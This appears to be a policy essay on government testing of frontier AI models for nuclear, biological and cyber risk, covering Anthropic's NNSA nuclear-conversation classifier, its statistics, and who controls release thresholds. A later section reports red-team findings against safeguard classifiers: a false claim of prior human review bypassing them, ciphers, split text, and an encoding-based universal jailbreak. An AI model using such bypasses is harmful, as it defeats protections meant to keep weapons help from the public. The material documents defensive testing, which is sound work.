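The NNSA could check how thorough its testing is by training an openly available model on a known set of secrets, inside the classified cloud, and giving it to testers who had not seen the set. A clean result from Claude would be much stronger evidence if the testers recovered nearly all of the secrets than if they recovered a third. It is not publicly known whether the agency has tried anything like this.

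The claim about training data is the weaker part of the argument. Howard Morland wrote his hydrogen bomb article without secret documents, by picking out the right facts and asking the right questions, and language models have become better at both. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5 was strong at combining knowledge from different fields, but that Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with new ideas in biology and tended to return to the same design however they asked. So a model trained only on public material might get part of the way to a nuclear secret. How far it gets is worth measuring, which only people who know the secret can do.

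Khlaaf's argument also depends on the testers having found nothing, which neither side has said. If they found nothing because Claude lacked the data, that would still be good news about that model, but a poor basis for confidence in the next one.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which Khlaaf wrote with Sarah Myers West, makes the broader complaint behind this objection, that AI companies have taken over judgments about acceptable risk and weakened the thresholds that societies long applied to nuclear and other safety-critical systems. The NNSA's testing partly answers this complaint, because the NNSA is a government agency. But the Energy Department was also becoming a customer of Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.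 Anthropic has listed the nuclear filter among its past projects with the department, next to the rollout of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons design laboratory. None of this shows that the testers were lenient, but it is a reason to want someone else to check their work.

### The order behind the tests

The tests began as a voluntary arrangement, with some encouragement from the White House. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, chemical or biological threats. A year later, his National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) gave the department 120 days to work towards rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the NNSA.

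Biden wanted facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests using Restricted Data. He also asked for automated evaluations that officials would keep up to date, an interface for human red teams, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into government facilities quickly. He reserved nuclear risk for the Energy Department and put the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in charge of unclassified testing for other hazards. This division probably helps explain why NIST's pre-release tests in 2026 left out nuclear weapons.

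Neither order is still in force. President Trump revoked the first in January 2025. On June 5, 2026, he signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). NSPM-11's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. The addressees of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) include the Secretary of Energy. The public text contains no order to the NNSA like the one in NSM-25, although a classified order could exist.

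The NNSA doesn't need a presidential order to test a model that a company offers it, because preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is part of its job and the Energy Department controls access to Restricted Data. But with an order and a deadline, the agency has to find staff and money for work it could otherwise neglect when budgets are tight.

In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, which it set up with Amazon Web Services as part of its digital modernization. A system like that could hold both a model and a nuclear answer key, but it would still need people whose job was to use it for testing.

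### What remains

In November 2024, under Biden, the AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to share expertise between agencies. Its founding members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The taskforce has outlasted Biden's orders, and CAISI still convenes it. Evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A weapons scientist could in principle join a test this way without their laboratory having its own contract with the developer.

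On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for government testing before and after a model's release, joint research, and testing in classified environments. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It also said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities. Those were presumably the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024.

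These agreements are better than the NNSA's pilot in two ways. CAISI can get a model early enough for a bad result to delay its release. The agreements also cover more developers, which matters because testing Claude for nuclear risks reveals little about what Google's or xAI's models can do. But the agreements only permit classified testing. The announcement refers to national security risks in general and does not mention nuclear weapons, and CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. For a classified nuclear test of a model to take place, the developer would have to lend the model, CAISI would have to bring in the Energy Department, and the NNSA would have to free up scientists with clearances, and none of them is required to do so.

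### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over military use of Claude showed how fragile such an arrangement can be. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for weapons that act without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cites a Washington Post report that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

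About an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon declared it one on March 5, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Shortly after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI said it would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

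A ban on working with Anthropic's technology would seem to cover testing Claude, since testers have to use the model, even though the dispute had nothing to do with whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. The outcome is not public, and it is not known whether the NNSA still tests Claude.

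The ban did not end all secret work with the company. In June, an official told the Associated Press that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems. The model had identified vulnerabilities within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). In the same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Classified testing was thus possible during the dispute, and the agencies evidently made an exception for a test that helped them protect their own networks. The NNSA had less to gain for itself from testing Claude's knowledge of weapons.

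Anthropic's system cards offer weak evidence that the NNSA may have stopped testing the company's models between February and June 2026. The February card, for Claude Opus 4.6, has a summary of "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" risks. The corresponding summaries in the June card for Mythos 5 and the September card for Mythos 5.1 cover only chemical and biological risks. The evidence is weak because Anthropic never published the NNSA's results, so their absence from the later cards is not a change. Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy in the same period, and the current version has no nuclear threshold to report on.

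The law firm Crowell (2026) points out that NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. If officials applied that to testing agreements, other developers could lose access to nuclear expertise because of a disagreement about surveillance, while their models stayed on sale and became no safer. This would hurt the public more than the companies, which could release their next models without the test. An explicit exception for safety testing would avoid the problem with very little downside for the government.

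## How secret knowledge was turned into a filter for nuclear conversations

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The classifier is an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. It is the best-documented case of nuclear secrets shaping a safeguard in a commercial AI product.

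### From secret findings to a shareable list

The filter started from the NNSA's list of risk indicators, which Anthropic describes as a way to tell conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is not public, so this example is invented. Two users ask how uranium enrichment plants work, one to compare their electricity use and the other to learn how to hide a plant from inspectors. The second request would worry anyone, so the list is presumably most useful for questions that look dull to an outsider but would worry a weapons scientist.

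A list like this can be less secret than an answer key because the filter does not have to check whether Claude's answers are right. Watching for certain topics and combinations of topics may be enough to detect that a user is moving towards weapon design. The list still gives some idea of which steps the NNSA considers important, which is a good reason not to publish it.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier. They could not test it on the NNSA's material because it was classified, or on users' conversations because of privacy. Instead, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked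 whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

Each correction gave Anthropic a little knowledge of the hazards. If the NNSA objected to a label, the company learned that a certain kind of question was more or less worrying than it had thought, even if the agency could not explain why.

### What the test results imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. News reports led with the last figure, rounded to 96%, but it is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

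Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were concerning, but we can calculate it from the other figures. All the errors were concerning prompts that the classifier missed. These made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so the concerning prompts must have been 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the total. A filter that flagged every prompt would therefore have scored 73% on this test. Almost every conversation in real traffic is innocent, so a filter could be almost 100% accurate there without flagging anything.

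If there were 300 prompts, the results were roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The 81 benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out a false-alarm rate above about 3.6%, but not one of 1% or 2%. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% range of about 91% to 97%.

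Those ranges account only for chance, and the choice of prompts may matter more. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, which makes them easier to sort than many real conversations. The filter and its test were also both based on NNSA material, so a good score shows that the filter follows the agency's guidance but not that the guidance is complete. The final figures are probably too favorable if they came from prompts that Anthropic had already used to improve the filter, but it is not public whether they did.

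Axios first reported the 5.2% as innocent conversations that the filter had wrongly flagged, then corrected it to harmful ones that the filter had let through. These misses are unlikely to be random. A user who found a style of question that the filter missed, such as phrasing everything as reactor coursework, could keep using it. Someone developing a weapon would probably need many conversations, and the filter would almost certainly catch at least one of them if misses were random.

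### False alarms when almost everyone is innocent

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when real cases are very rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. Anthropic has published neither figure, so both are assumptions. In 100,000 conversations, the filter would flag about 1,000 innocent ones and would probably catch the concerning one. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 50 hours to check them all, and would read about a thousand innocent people's chats.

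A 1% false-positive rate is realistic for a current monitor. In October 2026 Anthropic described a newer method called self-assessment, in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that at this rate the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It looks for all kinds of misuse, which together are surely much more common than attempts to build a nuclear weapon, so it produces far fewer false alarms for each real case than a monitor for nuclear weapons alone would.

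The example may overstate the nuclear filter's false alarms, because it gives a conversation about cooking the same chance of setting one off as a conversation about reactors. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 100,000 conversations touch on anything nuclear, and that the filter makes mistakes only among those.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Innocent conversations at risk | False alarms for each concerning conversation |
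|---|---|---|
| 1% | All 99,999 | About 1,000 |
| 3.6% | All 99,999 | About 3,600 |
| 1% | 99 on nuclear topics | About 1 |
| 3.6% | 99 on nuclear topics | About 4 |

One or four false alarms for each real case would be easy to manage, but a thousand would not be without a further step to sort them. The published test cannot distinguish between these situations. To show that the false-alarm rate across all conversations was below one in 100,000, Anthropic would need about 300,000 innocent conversations with no false alarms. Its own traffic contains far more than that, though someone would have to confirm that any flagged conversations were innocent.

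### What happened in real traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already using it experimentally to monitor a percentage of Claude traffic. It did not disclose the percentage, which matters because a filter covering a random tenth of conversations would be expected to catch at most about a tenth of the concerning ones, however accurate it was.

Real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the filter flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic did not name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed nuclear sites in Iran that June. An average error rate can hide such false alarms because they cluster in weeks when many people ask about the same news. People writing test prompts a month earlier would not have known to include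 that news.

Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about Iran's uranium might look suspicious alone, but it looks ordinary beside hundreds of similar ones from the same week. If such a step cleared 99% of the false alarms (another assumption), the thousand in the first example would fall to ten. The second step cannot recover anything the classifier missed, because it covers only flagged conversations. It might also clear someone who was using the news as cover.

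There is less evidence that the filter catches real threats. Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know that the filter was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the filter flagged them. The test was fair in that they had not written the prompts with the filter in mind, but they also had no reason to disguise their interest in nuclear weapons the way a spy would. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or report catching anyone who was trying to develop a weapon.

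### What outsiders can check

All the published figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can do little with them beyond the arithmetic above. Without the NNSA's list or the test prompts, outsiders cannot judge whether the labels were right. Sending Claude suspicious questions would not help much either, since a monitoring filter can flag a conversation without the user noticing.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a filter is switched on. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's classifiers for biological weapons had not covered conversations with contractors for eleven months. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own risk report. The company deserves some credit for disclosing it, but a gap in the nuclear filter could also last for months before anyone outside heard of it.

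Anthropic could publish some of the missing information while revealing almost nothing about weapons. It could give the share of traffic that the filter covers, how many conversations it flags in a month, how many of those remain flagged after the second step, and when the NNSA last updated the list. This information would show whether the filter is a working safeguard or a pilot that has been left running.

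### Whether other developers have adopted it

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other major developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the tool or has built one like it with the NNSA, though some may have done so without announcing it. The Forum's working group on nuclear risks wants its members to develop shared safeguards, but the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says the group releases material only after careful expert review, because publications on the subject could be hazardous.

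The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on its nuclear security workshops suggests only modest enthusiasm for such filters. It lists classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models and limiting what is made public. It does not name any company that has adopted Anthropic's method. It also says that harmful nuclear knowledge, unlike harmful biological or chemical knowledge, can be hard to identify apart from threats to critical infrastructure. A filter trained on weapons development could easily miss questions about guards, fences and delivery schedules from someone planning to rob a storage site.

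Copying the method may also be harder than the spokesperson implied. Another developer could easily build the software, but it would need the NNSA's permission to use the list and the agency's time to check the results. OpenAI seems well placed to ask. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the NNSA (2025) said that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of its weapons laboratories. A small company without such contacts would find it harder. The method hardly works for open-weight models, because users can leave the filter out.

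### A safeguard without a threshold

The filter flags conversations regardless of what Claude can do. It would flag a user asking for help with a bomb even if the model were bad at physics, and that flag can be useful because the conversation still reveals something about the user. The NNSA's list helps Anthropic recognize a worrying conversation, but it does not establish how good at weapons work a model must be before the company should delay its release.

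Anthropic's May 2025 policy, in force when it announced the filter, had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current policy has none for nuclear weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, GovAI notes, Anthropic commits to protections that include classifiers once a model reaches the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of its two thresholds for these weapons, and it released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

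No similar rule covers the nuclear filter. Anthropic could probably switch it off without breaking its scaling policy, and if the filter began to flag ten times as many conversations, the policy's thresholds would not require the company to hold back its next model. Because the filter isn't tied to a threshold, it can run before any test has shown that a model is dangerous, which is valuable when the tests are slow and their results secret. But the NNSA influenced only what counts as a suspicious conversation. Anthropic decided whether to have a filter, how much traffic it would cover and which models to release.

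## Whether government expertise changes the thresholds that developers set

Controlling a threshold involves writing it, designing the tests for it, judging whether a model has reached it, and acting on that judgment by delaying a release or adding safeguards. A government agency can do one of these without the others. When the NNSA tested Claude, its scientists chose the questions and marked the answers, while Anthropic still wrote its own thresholds and decided whether to release the model.

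Each of these powers is limited on its own. If an agency writes the threshold but the company judges the results, the company can interpret loose wording generously. An agency that judges results against a threshold the company wrote can only determine whether the model crosses that threshold, not whether the company chose the right one. An agency with every power except that of blocking a release could correctly judge a model dangerous and still see it go on sale.

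### Who holds each power

Anthropic can change its thresholds without asking any government. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also used outside evaluators and says their input contributes to its decisions about risk and release.

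OpenAI also rates its own models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has no heading for nuclear weapons. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI wrote several of the biology tests itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments that OpenAI collected from seven academics. Another biology test, on simulated laboratory work, came from a private firm, Sequitur Research.

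As recently as November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included nuclear and radiological information among the company's risk domains. Google judges the results of its evaluations itself. Its vice president of responsibility, Helen King, cited those evaluations in July 2026 when she said that its models had not reached the critical level in biology, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She added that Google would not launch a model that had reached it without appropriate safeguards. A corporate governance body has to approve the safety case before a general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives outside parties a role only "where required or appropriate". An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety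 Framework v3.1*, describes the current version as an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

| Power | Nuclear | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | Google DeepMind, as of November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have no specific threshold. | Each company |
| Designing the test | The NNSA, for the Claude models it tested | Each company and its contractors. CAISI also runs tests. |
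| Judging the result | The NNSA marks the answers, and the company decides what they mean for a release. | Each company |
| Acting on it | Each company | Each company |

The government has the most influence over tests for nuclear risks, but Anthropic no longer has a threshold for those tests. One of its remaining thresholds, for models that automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, could in principle apply because it lists weapons development among the fields where such automation would be dangerous. But a model could greatly help a weapons program long before it replaced a whole team, and Anthropic currently tests for this threshold only in AI research.

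Anthropic and OpenAI each use the same threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but they test less for chemical ones. Anthropic had experts probe Mythos 5.1 on both, while its automated tests covered viruses, DNA and RNA. In the GPT-6.2 card, the main headings under "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" are for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities.

### Why the bottleneck steps matter so much

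Suppose causing some harm takes ten steps. Someone working without AI has a 90% chance of completing each of eight steps and a 10% chance of completing each of the other two, which are the bottlenecks. If the chances are independent and each step allows one attempt, the person completes all ten about 0.4% of the time.

| | Chance on each of eight easy steps | Chance on each of two bottleneck steps | Chance of completing all ten |
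|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11% |

Model A makes the eight easy steps certain to succeed, which slightly more than doubles the overall chance of success. Model B helps only with the two bottlenecks but multiplies the overall chance by 25. A test that counted the steps each model helps with would score Model A at eight and Model B at two, wrongly ranking Model A as more dangerous. A developer whose threshold was help with at least five of the ten steps would restrict Model A and release Model B.

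Averaging the success rates over the ten steps doesn't distinguish the models either, because the average is 0.82 for both. Raising the success rate at one bottleneck from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the overall chance of success by five, and a model would have to perfect about 15 easy steps to do the same. A developer who did not know how likely people were to fail at each step without the model could not discover this through more testing.

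Real projects are more complicated, mostly because people can try again. If someone could attempt a step twenty times, with a 10% chance of success each time, they would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so the step would hardly be a bottleneck. Whether they can repeat it depends on how much material each attempt uses, how long it takes, and whether they can tell that it failed. The records of a weapons program would contain this kind of information.

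Anthropic writes that the weapons processes it evaluates "frequently have many bottlenecks", and it tests whether models can help with long, multi-step tasks as well as single questions. For nuclear weapons, though, it can't find out how hard each step is. An agency could give the company a weight for each question, but a very large weight would reveal where a bottleneck was. It would be safer for the agency to apply the weights itself and report only a total, which is roughly the kind of high-level result the NNSA gave Anthropic.

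### What the government needs from the developer

An agency that knows the bottlenecks also needs skill at elicitation to find out whether a model helps with them. Suppose an agency tests Model B on the right two steps, but its staff are poor at elicitation and the model raises their chance of completing each step only from 0.1 to 0.15. The agency would estimate the overall chance at about 1%, while a more skilled user of the same model could reach 11%. Even with access to all the classified information, the agency would conclude that Model B was no more dangerous than Model A.

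Anthropic's September 2025 account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI shows how much help government testers can need. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then improve it. The testers could also see the scores Anthropic's safety classifiers gave their attempts, and they received details of the safeguards' design and lists of specific prohibited requests. The two sides were in contact every day at critical times.

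A company that wanted a reassuring result could provide less of this help without refusing the test, and the agency might not notice. A government can at least hire people who are skilled at elicitation. A developer can't gain classified knowledge by hiring weapons scientists, because they remain bound by the secrecy rules after they join.

### Biological tests and the decision of May 2025

Anthropic left the testing for nuclear risk to the NNSA and published almost nothing about the results. In biology, the companies run their own studies and publish many of the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. One group had only basic internet resources,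 and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, the plans scored 25% on average without Claude and 63% with it, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards that it had not used for a model release before. These include classifiers that block dangerous conversations and tighter security for the model's weights.

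In this case, a threshold affected a release, and the evidence came from Anthropic. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the threat models in the card focused on biology, according to a summary of the company's evaluations. Nothing published suggests that the NNSA's nuclear results influenced the decision.

The scores are also hard to interpret. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually good participants could noticeably change the average. Deloitte's rubric graded key steps toward a weapon, and nobody tried to carry out a plan, so the meaning of 63% depends on how the rubric weighted those steps. In the ten-step example, two models with the same average differ elevenfold in the danger they create. Scientists who have seen the records of state programs could help choose the weights.

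Developers have some threat intelligence of their own in biology because they can see what a group asks their models, whereas an intelligence agency may know what the group has bought. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

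### What has happened since

Anthropic now treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, which concerns known weapons. It still says this is hard to establish with full confidence. For its Mythos Preview model of April 2026, Anthropic ran two uplift trials in biology, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. The safeguards for CB-1 are already in place, so new evidence about that threshold has little effect on what the company does.

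CB-2, which covers novel weapons, is the threshold that could still change a decision. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Despite judging that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic applied expanded biological safeguards and kept them for later models, including Opus 5.5 in September.

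Anthropic has also loosened its safeguards. In August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but deciding which requests are harmless takes knowledge of the hazards, and Anthropic made the final decision.

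Deciding whether Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, reached the CB-2 threshold depended heavily on judgment. In an exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. None of the plans scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Without such a number, a government expert who disagreed with Anthropic could not point to a clear rule.

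The definition of CB-2 also includes the factual claim that scarce human expertise is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. If the main barrier were large-scale production or reliable equipment, the company would be watching for the wrong ability. People who know the history of state weapons programs can check that claim better than people who know the model.

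### Whether a government finding has moved a threshold

No published threshold for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons appears to have changed because of a government finding. Anthropic's policy is the best place to look for such a change, because the company has worked closely with the NNSA, CAISI and UK AISI and lists every revision.

The change that most suggests government influence came on March 31, 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. The NNSA's pilot had ended the month before, and the agency's scientists know state programs best. But Anthropic (2026) describes the revision as minor in its list of policy updates and doesn't attribute it to the NNSA. The new threshold also covered chemical and biological weapons, so the idea could easily have come from somewhere else.

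Anthropic later dropped the nuclear and radiological parts of its weapons thresholds, most likely when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The NNSA could have influenced this change too. If its testing had found that Claude was little help with nuclear weapons, Anthropic would have had a good reason to concentrate on biology. Neither the policy's changelog nor the list of updates gives this explanation, and the public can't check it against the NNSA's results.

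In May 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version better tracked "the threat model of concern". It again credited no government finding. The next month it used the new wording in its difficult judgment about Mythos 5. Even if the revision was an improvement, the company rewrote the standard shortly before applying it to its own model, and it didn't need anyone else's permission.

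Governments could also influence how a company applies a threshold without changing its wording. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic training. If an official convinced the company that a certain kind of help was more dangerous than it seemed, the company would interpret "significantly" differently, but no change would appear in the changelog. The lack of a published change is therefore good evidence that governments do not write the thresholds, but much weaker evidence that they have no influence on how companies apply them.

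### What CAISI and UK AISI changed

Anthropic's account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI describes safeguards in detail but is vague about threat models. Both agencies attacked early versions of its classifiers, including before the release of Opus 4. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers entirely. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and split dangerous text into innocent-looking pieces.

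The most important finding was a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. It encoded conversations in a way that the classifiers did not recognize. Anthropic says it "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that method, which suggests that it considered the finding important.

Anthropic says that the agencies' views on evidence requirements, monitoring and rapid response were "invaluable" for testing its assumptions, and that the agencies identified places where its threat models might need more evidence. Anthropic doesn't say which assumptions or threat models these were, what evidence it added, or whether any conclusion changed. It mentions no change to a threshold in this account.

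Little of the work it describes required secret knowledge of weapons. Getting a forbidden request past a classifier mostly takes skill with AI systems, and a clever outsider with enough access could have done much of this work. Anthropic says that governments bring expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modeling, which may have helped the testers choose realistic attacks. But the best-documented influence of governments on a developer's safeguards came mainly from knowledge of AI models, an area where the developer is supposed to be strong.

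OpenAI also uses UK AISI for work of this kind. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (how well people can follow what it is doing). These tests are useful checks on OpenAI, but they don't require access to a weapons program's records.

### Advice without authority

Government expertise arguably only advises developers. Under the frameworks, if the NNSA told Anthropic that Claude would save a weapons program six months, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide how to respond. Because there is no nuclear threshold, they wouldn't have to explain why the finding fell short of one. The company can also choose which advice to publicize, and it is more likely to write about a weakness it has fixed than about a warning it rejected.

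Anthropic's current policy makes this problem slightly worse. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. At both thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The recommendations include a stricter standard, which requires a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A government finding that the safeguards fell short of that standard would embarrass Anthropic, but would not oblige it to withdraw the model.

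But advice has changed what companies release, including advice from a private tester in late 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization with no power over OpenAI, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. It tested several versions of the model, including one with the separate biological classifiers disabled. That version rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model now refused every such request, even without the classifiers. OpenAI released it on November 17.

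The case is limited as evidence because the versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the change added a second layer of protection. The change also took about a week and does not seem to have delayed the launch. Developers can most easily follow advice that arrives before the release, identifies a specific fault and takes little work to act on. The classifier findings from CAISI and UK AISI were also specific, though restructuring the safeguards must have taken Anthropic more work.

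A finding about nuclear weapons would probably lack two of these advantages, because secrecy could keep the NNSA from telling the company what the fault is, and a safe response could be expensive. The company might still act, since few executives would want to explain later why they ignored a warning from the country's nuclear weapons agency.

Developers also know that governments have powers that don't depend on the developers' own safety frameworks. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with Commerce Department export controls. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). Because CAISI belongs to the same department, a developer has reason to take a warning from CAISI more seriously than one from a university, although nothing in the notice suggests that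 CAISI's testing led to the controls.

Government expertise has clearly improved safeguards, and it may have influenced how companies judge their models. But there is no good evidence that it has moved control of the thresholds for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons from developers to government. A stronger test would be a case where an agency considered a model too dangerous to release and the company disagreed, but no such dispute over these weapons appears to be public. For cyber capability, the US government has gone beyond advice and set a threshold itself.

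## The classified threshold for cyber capability in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the director of the NSA the power to set a capability threshold for AI models. A model good enough at hacking to reach the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", whether or not its developer agrees. Both the threshold and the tests behind it are classified.

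### The text of the order

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold for designating models as covered. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

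The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it and the government choose together. This limited release is meant to let a bank or a power company, for example, use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before hackers have anything similar. The order sets no waiting period before the public release.

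An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His adviser David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

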